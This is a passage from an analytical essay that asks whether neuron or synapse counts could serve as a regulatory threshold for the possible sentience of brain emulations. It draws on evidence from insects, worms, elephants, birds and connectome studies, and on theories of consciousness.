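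Some insects also remain sensitive long after an injury. Fruit flies that have lost a leg try to escape from mild heat that uninjured flies ignore, even three weeks after the injury. Decapitated flies can't complete the escape even when the nerve cord in the body is intact, so the response needs the head. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for lasting sensitivity in black garden ants. They cut off or burned the end of one leg in some ants, handled others without injuring them, and placed all of them on a slowly warming plate. Each group had 70 to 100 ants.

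Four days later, the ants with a cut leg began to speed up at 36 °C, compared with 38 °C for the uninjured ants. The burned ants didn't speed up until 40 °C, the opposite of what sensitisation predicts. On a second measure, the share of time spent moving, both injured groups reacted at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants. Vorjans and colleagues don't claim that ants feel pain, but these mixed findings make it harder to treat the ants' response to injury as only momentary.

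### The worm problem

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons but passes several of the same tests. Worms can learn to associate tastes, smells and temperatures with good or bad outcomes. Morphine delays their escape from heat, and higher doses delay it longer. A hungry worm will cross a noxious barrier to reach food. Birch and his colleagues weren't convinced by the barrier experiment, because one reflex may simply suppress another.

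The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine assumes that worms aren't conscious and concludes that any marker they satisfy, such as making trade-offs or learning from harm, must be a poor one. Someone who started by trusting the markers would conclude that worms may well be sentient. The evidence can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether 302 neurons could possibly be enough for sentience.

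If Irvine's argument works, it also weakens the case for sentience in bees, but by less. Gibbons and colleagues point out that their bees acted on learned cues, while the worms and hermit crabs in earlier trade-off studies sensed the stimuli directly. The worm evidence therefore leaves some room for a sentience threshold between the worm's 302 neurons and the fly's 140,000, but it doesn't support a threshold of a million.

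It also makes a threshold hard to set from the evidence. The only way to learn which brain sizes come with sentience is to check animals with different brain sizes for signs of it. If those signs become unreliable in very small brains, the method fails at the sizes where the threshold ought to go. Theories of consciousness may not help, since Shriver finds that most of the leading ones include no claims about neuron numbers.

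### Where the neurons are

At the other end of the scale, most of the neurons in a mammal's brain may have little to do with feeling. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human average, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum.

Their figures for each region give three different answers to how elephants compare with humans.

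| Part of the brain | Elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Everything except cortex and cerebellum | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person in its whole brain, but a third as many in its cortex. The two species have equal counts in the last row, which includes the midbrain. Some theories that Birch takes seriously locate simple experience there. We can't determine from the totals which of these comparisons is relevant.

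The elephant has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. The cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons also varies among the elephant's smaller relatives. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, which covers five species from the same branch of the mammals, gives an average of 66%, but only 53% for the golden mole.

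Humans are closer to the usual pattern, but around four-fifths of our neurons are still in the cerebellum. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 19% in the cortex, and very few are anywhere else. People born without a cerebellum are therefore a natural test of whether neuron counts track sentience, because they have perhaps 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number, even if the rest of the brain develops normally.

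*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two such people. One was a 55-year-old accountant who went to the doctor with back pain. She had always had poor balance and had broken bones in falls, and doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two. The other was a 70-year-old retired mechanic whose complaints included three months of headaches. His speech had been badly slurred all his life, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. Neither had a brain scan as a child, so nobody knew the cerebellum was missing.

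People without a cerebellum are impaired by its absence. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call the unimpaired person without a cerebellum a "neuromyth", since every well-studied case had both movement and cognitive problems. The severity varies widely. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman with mild impairment. The 48-year-old man in *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had serious delays in childhood, including emotional ones, that improved over the years.

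But these people are clearly sentient. Leck and Pickett's patients sought help partly because they were in pain. The cerebellum may shape feelings, and some patients with damage to it show blunted emotion, but people can plainly suffer without a cerebellum. If the weight given to pain were proportional to neuron count, the accountant's back pain would count for about a fifth as much as anyone else's, which few people would accept.

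A regulator could respond by counting only neurons outside the cerebellum. That would be an improvement, because a model of only an elephant's cerebellum would no longer rank as almost three times the size of a human brain. But it requires judging which brain regions matter for feeling, and the main reason for using a count was to avoid such judgements.

### What birds add

Birds are mostly evidence against brain size as a measure of sentience, though they are sometimes cited against neuron counts. Parrots and crows solve problems at a level that people associate with apes, using brains that weigh only a few grams. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) explained much of this ability by finding that parrot and songbird brains have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. In the part of the forebrain that does a job similar to the mammalian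 cortex, parrots had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons, and songbirds between 136 million and 2.17 billion (Lewis 2016, *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*). Even the lowest songbird figure is nearly twice the count for a whole mouse brain.

This supports using neuron counts, because they match behaviour where brain weight doesn't, but it also makes totals harder to compare. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives the ratio of these forebrain neurons to cerebellar neurons as 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. If a parrot and a mammal had the same number of neurons in the two regions combined, the parrot would have about three times as many in the forebrain, but a single threshold for all animals would treat the two as equal.

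### How firm are the numbers?

Even the human neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that researchers can't properly justify the familiar figure of 86 billion, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Across that range, Shriver's human-to-chicken ratio would vary from about 280 to 450. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others, but no one proposes that they have twice the capacity to suffer.

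None of this affects whether a human brain would exceed a threshold of a few million neurons, but it does matter for farmed fish. Researchers have published neuron counts for only a few tiny fish species, such as the guppy (4.3 million) and the adult zebrafish (10 million). MacAskill's figure of 20 million for the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish weighing a few grams, depends on the assumption that half its brain cells are neurons. Nobody has counted the neurons of an adult farmed salmon, which weighs about 4,000 times as much as a zebrafish.

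Estimates of the salmon's neuron count vary widely. FoodImpacts, an online calculator that compares the effects of different foods on animal welfare, gives salmon the zebrafish's 10 million. Richard Bruns and Jim Davies, who estimated moral weights for several species, used a range of 8 to 64 million. The low end can't be right, because it is below the count for the zebrafish, which weighs less than a gram. A curve that the group Invincible Wellbeing fitted to 131 species predicts 1.9 billion for a salmon, but most of the large animals in that data are birds and mammals, whose brains are much bigger for their bodies. A rough correction for this difference lowers the estimate to about 130 million. The highest estimate is more than 200 times the lowest, so a regulator would need an actual count before applying a threshold to a salmon emulation.

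The mouse brain is usually estimated to have about 70 million neurons, and scientists have studied it far more than the salmon brain. A modest error could still matter for a threshold near that figure. If the mouse estimate were as uncertain as Goriely thinks the human one is, the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 81 million.

### Two trial lines

An ethics board could exempt emulations of animals with fewer than 1 million neurons, or set the cutoff at 50 million. The table lists the animals whose emulations would need review under each cutoff.

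| Animal | Neurons | Line at 1 million | Line at 50 million | Reasons to doubt an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | exempt | exempt | Learning and trade-offs, but their meaning is in dispute |
| Fruit fly larva | about 3,000 | exempt | exempt | Weak; Birch lists insect larvae for further study |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | exempt | exempt | EU law protects it once it feeds independently |
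| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | exempt | exempt | Learning from shocks; lasting sensitivity after injury |
| Honeybee | about 960,000 | exempt | exempt | Learning from shocks; wound-grooming; trade-offs |
| Guppy | 4.3 million | review | exempt | Birch counts every adult vertebrate as a candidate |
| Zebrafish (adult) | 10 million | review | exempt | Same as the guppy |
| Cleaner wrasse | perhaps 20 million | review | exempt | Same as the guppy |
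| Salmon | 8 million to 1.9 billion | review | unknown | Same as the guppy |
| Mouse | about 70 million | review | review | |
| Chicken | 220 million | review | review | |
| Human | about 86 billion | review | review | |
| African elephant | 257 billion | review | review | |

The million-neuron line excludes every insect in the table, though the honeybee falls only 4% short. This contradicts the behavioural evidence most clearly for bees and flies. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that a fruit fly can learn to avoid a smell after one pairing with a shock and still remember it a day later. Flies can also learn when there is a gap between the cue and the shock. This ability is called trace conditioning, and the philosopher Colin Allen has suggested it as a marker of conscious experience. The line would probably exclude crabs and lobsters too, since the figure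 usually quoted for a lobster is about 100,000 neurons. The UK government, however, judged the evidence good enough to recognise both as sentient in law.

Raising the threshold to 50 million neurons makes the problem worse, because it also exempts emulations of guppies, adult zebrafish and cleaner wrasse. European law already protects these fish in experiments because they are vertebrates, so a laboratory would need permission to harm a living zebrafish but not its emulation. Some people would accept that difference because they think emulations are less likely to feel anything, but that reason also applies to emulations of mice and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

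A high neuron count is a better reason to require a review than a low count is to skip one. Every whole animal in the table with a firm figure above 50 million neurons is a bird or a mammal, and few people would object to a review before someone emulates one. As long as a model covers a whole brain, a high count is a decent reason for concern. The errors all come from treating a low count as reassurance.

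Lowering the line would reduce the misses but create new problems. To cover the adult fly, the board would have to lower it to about 100,000 neurons, which is roughly how many the zebrafish larva has. European law protects the larva according to its stage of development, not its neuron count, but the status of a copy of the larva would then depend on small counting errors. To cover the worm as well, the board would have to lower the line to a few hundred neurons, and then nearly every model of a piece of brain tissue would need review.

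## Does any theory of consciousness set a minimum brain size?

Signs of pain are hard to interpret in very small brains, so animal behaviour alone can't show where to set a neuron threshold. A theory of consciousness might, if experience depends on a process that needs a minimum number of neurons. Regulators could then safely exempt every model below that minimum. Consciousness here means having any experience at all, so a brain too small for consciousness would also be too small to suffer.

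*Consciousness in the Brain* (Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet, 2026) describes the leading theories by their mechanisms, such as feedback between brain areas or the broadcasting of information across the brain. None of these mechanisms has a set minimum number of neurons.

### The small-network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that the lack of a minimum size is a problem for theories of consciousness. Whatever feature a theory treats as the source of consciousness, the smallest network that has it is usually tiny. Defenders of the theory must then accept that this network is conscious or admit that they have left something out.

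Some theories tie consciousness to feedback, in which neurons send signals back to the neurons that drive them. Two neurons connected to each other can do this. Other theories tie it to neurons firing in step, which takes only three interconnected neurons. Others tie it to a loop between perception and action. A thermostat has such a loop, and two neurons can act as its sensor and switch. In another theory, neurons compete until one wins and its activity settles into a stable state. That takes three competing neurons, three that feed them and perhaps one to control the process, so seven in all.

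Adding further conditions for consciousness, such as attention or cognition, doesn't do much to set a minimum brain size. Attention needs only one extra input from another group of cells, which can also be very small. A pocket calculator performs one cognitive task, finding the square root of 2, better than most people do, presumably without feeling anything.

Herzog and colleagues also satisfy a seemingly more demanding 1998 proposal by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, using nine neurons in three clusters of three. The proposal requires a group of neurons that interact strongly with each other, interact only weakly with the rest of the network, and have a rich range of internal states. The links between clusters can be as weak as the designer likes. To make the states rich, each neuron holds *p* bits of information, and the three neurons in a cluster agree on one bit at a time by majority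 vote. The first bit takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, and each later bit half as long as the one before, so the cluster finishes in under 200 milliseconds however large *p* is. Real neurons could not keep halving their voting time for long, but a programmer can give simulated neurons many states and very short time steps.

The argument depends on the intuition that such small networks aren't conscious, which nobody can test. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who defends a feedback theory, is willing to grant them a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues reply that if two separate three-neuron networks are each conscious, it isn't clear whether connecting them produces one mind, leaves two, or creates several new ones.

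A minimum brain size is hard to set whether or not tiny networks are conscious. If they are, no threshold is low enough. If they aren't, the theories are missing a condition, and regulators can't work out how many neurons that condition requires.

### Could size be the missing condition?

Herzog and colleagues argue against the idea that consciousness appears only when a brain exceeds a certain number of neurons. They give the example of a chain of 10 billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. There is no obvious reason to think this chain is more likely to be conscious than a chain of three.

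Size alone isn't enough for consciousness, but a minimum size may still be necessary. Someone could defend a minimum directly by claiming that something changes when a network reaches a particular number of neurons, but they would need to explain why that number matters. An indirect defence is more plausible. If consciousness requires a mechanism with many parts, the minimum is the size of the smallest working version of that mechanism. To find that size, a theory would have to specify the mechanism precisely enough for someone to build the smallest version.

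### Theories based on the human cortex

Global workspace theory seems the most likely to require a large brain. It holds that many specialised systems work unconsciously in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them, making it available for functions such as memory, planning and speech. In its review *Invertebrate sentience*, the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics expects this to take more neurons than some rival theories require. Some workspace theorists also argue that broadcasting detailed experiences takes a lot of capacity. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, quotes a passage on his website Reducing Suffering that links the size of the cortex to a person's ability to see a single faint star.

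*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch 2020) explains why global workspace theory doesn't set a minimum brain size. A brain that broadcast information to every system a human has except speech would presumably still be conscious. Other systems could then be removed one at a time, starting with the one for understanding other minds. If any broadcast is enough, very simple robots are conscious, and if the full human set of systems is necessary, no other animal is. The evidence for the theory comes from healthy adults who can report what they experience, so it can't show which systems are dispensable. To find that out, researchers would first have to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what they hoped to learn from the theory.

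Workspace theorists use small models. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, used a highly simplified "minimal network" to study why people sometimes fail to notice obvious things. The model was a tool for understanding the brain, but it illustrates that a small network can reproduce some of the workspace's behaviour.

Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that people see something consciously when higher and lower visual areas keep exchanging signals about it, whether or not the frontal areas that support speech and judgement take part. If any feedback counts, two neurons are enough. If only feedback in the sensory cortex counts, the theory excludes every fly emulation, because flies have no cortex, but might include a simulated cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Such a model might see consciously without feeling anything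 good or bad, in which case it wouldn't be sentient.

Higher-order theories say that a state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. A pattern of red and green in the visual cortex becomes an experience when other regions, especially the prefrontal cortex, register something like "I am seeing a painting". Herzog and colleagues think their argument also applies here, and a short program can indeed keep a record of its own internal states. Some versions are much more demanding. In his 2024 book, Birch cites theorists who link consciousness to a type of frontal tissue called the granular prefrontal cortex, and so doubt that mammals other than primates are conscious. But this requirement concerns the type of tissue rather than the size of the brain, so a large mammal without that tissue would fail it just as a mouse would.

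### The midbrain and the insect brain

Other accounts require much less of a brain. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that midbrain structures are enough for basic experience, without any cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein applied his idea to insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They propose that the vertebrate midbrain builds a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, that this model is enough for experience, and that parts of the insect brain build the same kind of model. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker welcomed their work for correcting the impression that insects manage without central integration.

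Their account does exclude some animals, but not because of size. The animal behaviour researcher Robert Elwood explains that jellyfish and nematode worms lack these structures and seem to have little or no centralised decision-making. On this view, a worm emulation wouldn't be conscious, because of how the worm's nervous system works, and adding more neurons of the same kind wouldn't change that.

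*Arthropod spatial cognition* describes a wasp whose brain has only 215 neurons with nuclei, fewer than the worm's 302 neurons, though the wasp also has many neurons without nuclei. Even the smallest insects fly, mate and find hosts. If a brain this small contains a working version of the structure that Barron and Klein describe, it meets their condition.

The evidence for the midbrain account is weak. Merker relied heavily on children born with most of the cortex missing, whose carers said they recognised people and responded with emotion. Birch points out that these children still have varying amounts of cortex, which might explain the behaviour. He also cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess what is there better than chance. Their midbrain is intact, so a working midbrain doesn't seem to be enough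 for conscious vision. Klein and Barron (2016) accept that damage to the cortex can profoundly change what people experience, but doubt that it removes the capacity for experience. This has not convinced critics, and *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* describes the consensus in neuroscience as being that humans need a cortex for subjective experience.

Birch describes a trade-off between how well a theory of consciousness is supported and how many animals it covers. Researchers have good evidence that a complete human workspace is enough for consciousness, but that evidence reveals little about animals with a less complete one. The midbrain account covers many more animals, but its evidence comes from people who can't report their experiences. The theories that apply most directly to small brains therefore tend to have the weakest support, which makes it hard to set a minimum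 size.

### How few neurons does a function need?

The indirect defence of a minimum is weaker if the abilities associated with consciousness don't need many neurons, as Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue in *Are bigger brains better?* (2009). Models of neural networks suggest that very few neurons may be enough for attention, a sense of number and something like categorising objects. Chittka and Niven suggest that large animals have larger brains partly because their neurons have to be bigger, and partly because their brains repeat the same circuits many times. The repetition adds precision, detail and storage, but they doubt that it often produces new kinds of behaviour.

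Queen Mary, University of London, where Chittka works, issued a press release titled *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009). It said a few hundred neurons could be enough for counting and a few thousand could be enough to generate consciousness.

The neuron estimate for counting is easier to accept than the one for consciousness, because we can test whether a model counts by checking its answers. For consciousness, we can test only whether a model meets some theory's criteria, which is where the small-network argument applies. Models also tend to do one task at a time, whereas an insect brain has to combine many abilities. Chittka's recent work is more cautious. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) says there is still no formal certainty that insects are conscious, and no agreement even for humans about which combination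 of abilities and neural activity produces consciousness.

### Tomasik on weighting by size

Tomasik asks how much a brain's size should affect how much its suffering matters. He mostly discusses moral weight, but one of his arguments for considering size is about how likely a brain is to be conscious. If consciousness depends on a particular ability or pattern of computation, then a larger brain is more likely to have it, other things being equal. This seems right when people know nothing else about a brain, but as he notes, learning more about particular brains can overturn the conclusion.

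His other arguments for size are about moral weight. In one, which he credits to Robert Wiblin, a "Mouse+" has everything a mouse's brain has, plus extra machinery. It seems odd to give the extra machinery no value. Another argument is that larger brains do more in parallel, including more of the processing involved in pain.

Tomasik, however, argues that a signal's importance to an animal depends on how it compares with everything else the animal feels. He imagines Harry, who is doing jumping jacks to music. Harry's knee sends 50 pain signals while his brain produces 500 signals of enjoyment, so he carries on. Sam the snail also receives 50 pain signals, from an electric shock, but has only 5 signals of enjoyment. He recoils at once, and the experience may be one of the worst he has had.

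This argument, taken to its limit, implies that very simple systems matter enormously. For example, branch predictors are circuits in computer processors that guess what a program will do next. A wrong guess is, in a sense, the worst thing that can happen to such a circuit, but nobody thinks it matters much. Tomasik considers avoiding this problem by setting a minimum level of complexity, above which every mind counts equally. He prefers a continuous scale because a minimum would create absurd cases at the boundary.

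Tomasik suggests calculating moral weight by raising the number of neurons to a power between 0 and 1, which gives small brains more weight per neuron. His own intuition is that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 100,000 times as many neurons, which gives a power of 2/5. By this formula, about 200 fruit flies would have as much weight as one human, compared with 614,000 if weight were proportional to neuron count. Tomasik calls this quick and dirty, and he remains undecided about size. But if something like it is right, laboratories running thousands of fly emulations can't dismiss their moral weight because each one is small.

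He also separates the harm of a single injury from the suffering in a whole life. Suppose a human brain is a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are normally in distress. If a punch in the face raises that to 200,000, it adds distress in only 100,000 of the million parts. Over ten minutes, a real insect that is in distress a tenth of the time suffers for one minute, while the brain's parts suffer for a total of a million minutes, so lifetime suffering rises in proportion to size. The numbers are invented, but by this reasoning size may matter more in deciding whether to create an emulation than in deciding whether to allow a particular painful test on it.

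### Does the hardware matter?

Everything so far assumes that simulated neurons count the same as living ones. Overgaard (2021) notes in *Insect Consciousness* that theories differ on whether consciousness requires a particular physical structure or can arise in others. Integrated information theory, developed by Tononi, takes an unusual position on this.

Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is high when a system's parts affect one another so strongly that the whole carries more information than the parts do separately. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory grants some consciousness to a thermostat, a single light sensor and even an isolated proton. Critics have used the small-network argument against the theory because they consider this conclusion unacceptable.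 Tononi accepts it and answers that common sense is often wrong.

Φ is a property of physical systems. In a living brain, neurons act directly on other neurons. On an ordinary computer, a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory that the processor updates a few at a time. The parts that physically act on one another are transistors, and each directly affects only a few others. Their arrangement is the same whether the chip is simulating a worm, a person or the weather, so the theory's developers hold that emulations on conventional computers would have almost no consciousness, however many neurons they simulate. The conclusion could be different for a machine with a separate physical circuit for every neuron, wired together as in the brain.

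If integrated information theory is right, regulators should inspect chips and can ignore both the number of simulated neurons and the species. That approach would rely heavily on one theory. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues describe a 2025 study with 256 participants that tested integrated information theory against workspace theory. The study didn't consistently find the sustained activity in the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts, and it only partly supported the predictions of workspace theory.

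Tomasik separates physical size from algorithmic size. A computer built from Lego and one built from individual atoms could run the same program, and most people would probably say that the size of the machine makes no difference. In a harder case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire in a digital brain, so that two thinner circuits run the same computation side by side. If this creates no extra experience, each half must count for half as much as the original, which suggests that wire thickness mattered all along. Bostrom concludes that the insulator turns one mind into two, because the halves can now behave differently. Tomasik tends to agree that wire thickness matters little, if at all.

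Counting simulated neurons avoids the Lego problem, because a fly emulation has the same number of neurons on a laptop as in a data centre. But an inefficient program has a larger algorithmic size because it takes more steps to do the same job, and it seems wrong to give it more weight for that, just as it seems wrong to give more weight to Shriver's chain of redundant neurons. A simulated neuron may also do less than a living one. Tomasik points out that a living brain moves chemicals, pumps ions and reads genes, and an emulation at the level of neurons leaves most of this out. A mouse emulation could therefore have as many neurons as a mouse and still be a much simpler system. Tomasik thinks the living brain and the emulation both deserve significant weight, though not necessarily the same weight.

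### What a threshold could rest on

| Theory | Are many neurons enough? | Are many neurons necessary? | What an inspector would check instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No | Perhaps, but the number is unknown | Which systems receive the broadcast |
| Recurrent processing | No | No, if any feedback counts | Feedback, perhaps only in sensory cortex |
| Higher-order | No | No number given; some versions require a particular kind of cortex | Whether the model represents its own states |
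| Midbrain accounts | No | Only as many as the structure needs | A working midbrain or central complex |
| Integrated information | No | No | How the parts of the chip affect one another |

A size rule that exempts small models would depend on the numbers in the third column, which are either missing or tiny. The press release's figure of a few thousand neurons would set the threshold near the size of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000. A worm emulation would fall below that threshold, and it would also be exempt under the midbrain accounts, for different reasons. An adult fly emulation has nearly fifty times as many neurons as the larva, so it would exceed the threshold. Some theories would still exempt it for reasons other than size, either because a fly has no cortex or because the emulation runs on an ordinary chip.

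## Are synapse counts a better measure than neuron counts?

No theory of consciousness gives a usable minimum number of neurons. A regulator who still wanted a size rule could count synapses instead. Synapses may be the better unit because a brain differs from a heap of the same neurons in how the cells are connected, and most of the data in a detailed brain model records those connections.

A list of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses, each stored with its target neuron, would take up about 800 terabytes, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Storing a thousand bytes of settings for every neuron would add only 86 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing speed does. A synapse count therefore gives a fair idea of how big a machine the model needs, but the size of the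 machine is not yet a reason to think the model feels anything.

Synapse counts also weight brain regions differently from neuron counts. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the 139,255 neurons of a female fruit fly's brain. More than half (77,536) lie wholly within the visual areas, and only 32,388 lie wholly within the central brain. But the central brain has about 59% of the tissue in which synapses form, and roughly the same share of the synapses. A synapse count therefore gives more weight to the central brain, which includes the central complex, the structure behind one of the main arguments for insect experience.

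The human cerebellum probably holds a much smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons, because its most common cells receive only about four inputs each, while a neuron in the cortex receives thousands. If so, a synapse count would overestimate the impairment of people born without a cerebellum by less than a neuron count does.

Very large neurons are another reason to favour synapse counts. CT1, a visual neuron in the fly, adds only one to a neuron count, but it receives signals from 5,080 neurons and sends them to 6,399. Parts of such cells work somewhat independently, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that a wiring diagram should perhaps use these parts as its units instead of whole cells.

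### A piece of mouse brain against a whole fly

The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex studied by the MICrONS project seems to have about as many neurons as a fly brain but ten times as many synapses. The project's data page, *cortical mm3*, estimates 120,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports 524 million synapses, compared with the usual figure of 54.5 million for the fly.

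The two figures count different things. The fly figure includes only synapses with a checked neuron at both ends, whereas the mouse figure includes everything the software detected. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the fly, so the mouse figure is about four times the fly's when both are counted this way. By the stricter standard, the mouse figure would be the smaller one. Proofreaders had checked the output fibres of only 1,433 mouse neurons, and even at 14,000 synapses each, about the most the team reports for any fibre, those would come to 20 million.

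By the fair ratio, any limit between 130 million and 524 million synapses would prohibit a simulation of the mouse tissue but allow a faithful emulation of the whole fly. This seems backwards, because the fly's brain can run a body, learn from shocks and stay sensitive after an injury, while the piece of cortex has no midbrain and no body to protect.

A neuron limit of 130,000 would narrowly classify this pair correctly. A piece of mouse cortex has as many neurons as the fly brain at a little over one cubic millimetre, and as many synapses at less than a quarter of a cubic millimetre. Both measures ignore whether the model covers a whole brain, so both can rate a piece of cortex above a whole fly brain. This happens at a smaller volume with synapse counts because mouse cortical neurons have far more connections each (about 4,400, against 930 in the fly).

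The figure of 524 million also overstates how many synapses a model of the block could use, because many fibres enter the block from cells elsewhere in the brain. A modeller who simulates the block alone has to drop the synapses those fibres form or invent the signals that arrive through them, and a rule would have to specify whether those synapses count.

### How researchers count synapses

Software counted the half a billion synapses in the mouse block. Technicians first cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and five electron microscopes took roughly six months to photograph most of them. After software aligned the images, one set of neural networks traced the outlines of the cells, and another marked synaptic clefts, the narrow gaps where one neuron passes signals to the next. The software then assigned each cleft a sending cell and a receiving cell.

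To check the result, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand in 70 small samples. About 96% of the software's detections were real (its precision), and it found 89% of the synapses that were there (its recall). Bae and colleagues don't adjust their total for these errors. Doing so would raise it to about 565 million.

Fly synapses are smaller and harder to count. *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila* lists four signs that a person looks for: a cluster of the tiny sacs that hold the chemical signal, a T-shaped structure at the release point, the cleft, and a dark patch on the receiving cell. One release point usually faces several receiving cells. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues mapped much of the fly's central brain and found 9.5 million release points and 64 million receiving sites,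 either of which could be called the number of synapses.

Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues (2021) made the predictions behind the 130 million in *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset*. For every point in the images, their network estimates whether it belongs to a receiving site and, if so, the direction and distance to the matching release point. The researchers keep candidates that score above a cutoff. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, human annotators scored between 0.73 and 0.83 against each other, and the network scored 0.70 to 0.73 against people on the same samples. Better software therefore wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because experts don't always identify the same synapses in the same image.

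### One fly, many totals

The synapse total depends heavily on where researchers set the cutoff. Buhmann and colleagues chose a permissive one and got 244 million candidate synapses. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, researchers usually then drop candidates with a confidence score below 50 and ignore any pair of neurons joined by fewer than five synapses. The paper acknowledges that this probably undercounts the true connections.

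The totals below come from two flies. Those for the male are from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which maps the nerve cord as well as the brain.

| What is in the count | Female brain | Male brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at a permissive cutoff | 244 million (Buhmann and colleagues) | not given |
| Receiving sites detected | about 130 million (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 312 million (Berg and colleagues) |
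| Release points detected | not given | 46 million |
| Synapses with a checked neuron at both ends | 54.5 million | about 125 million (40.1% of 312 million) |
| Connected pairs of neurons | 2.7 million (five or more synapses) | 25.6 million |

A limit of 100 million synapses would apply to the female brain by the counts in the first two rows but not by the count in the fourth. The male has about a fifth more neurons than the female, partly because the male count includes the nerve cord, but more than twice as many synapses under either of the definitions that the two maps share. Some of the difference in synapses comes from the extra tissue, and much of the rest probably comes from different microscopes and detection software.

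The strict count also rises as proofreaders do more work. The receiving ends of most fly synapses lie on tiny twigs, and proofreaders have not yet joined many of those twigs to a neuron. After about 33 person-years of work on the female brain, 44.7% of receiving ends belonged to a checked neuron. In the newest map, Bates, Phelps and colleagues could identify the cells on both sides of only 18% of synapses (*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, 2026). Software changes also affect the count. *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that improved networks, run on images of the same female brain, were much more accurate for some difficult cell types.

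Synapse counts can differ greatly between brain maps, even for a single cell type. Kenyon cells, which the fly uses for learning, average 213 outgoing connections in the female brain map but 139 in the newer one. Bates and colleagues attribute this to their own software missing some connections. Flies also differ in how many cells they have. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that the most common cell type in the learning centre was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in another.

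Someone might reply that an inspector would count the synapses in the model, not in the animal, and that a program contains an exact number. That is true, but the modeller chooses the cutoff that produced it. Five synapses is a common minimum, and applying it to the female brain leaves 5,074 neurons with no connections at all. The modeller also chooses the unit. Two neurons in the fly's visual system share more than 2,400 synapses. In a model made of point neurons, if each synapse has strength *w* and there are *n* of them, a signal *s* from the first neuron delivers

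*n* × *w* × *s*

to the second. One synapse of strength *nw* delivers exactly the same amount. By merging synapses in this way, a modeller working from the male map could cut 125 million synapses to 25.6 million without changing anything that the model does. This is a serious flaw in a legal measure. A rule could count connected pairs instead, which is the number that the model's memory has to hold, but then it would no longer be counting synapses.

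### Human totals and the effect of age

The human figure is even less certain. A common round number is 100 trillion, which is below the range of 170 to 520 trillion given earlier. Totals of 100, 170 and 520 trillion correspond to averages of about 1,200, 2,000 and 6,000 synapses per neuron. No one has counted all the synapses in a human brain, so researchers count those in small samples and multiply, and the samples may not be typical.

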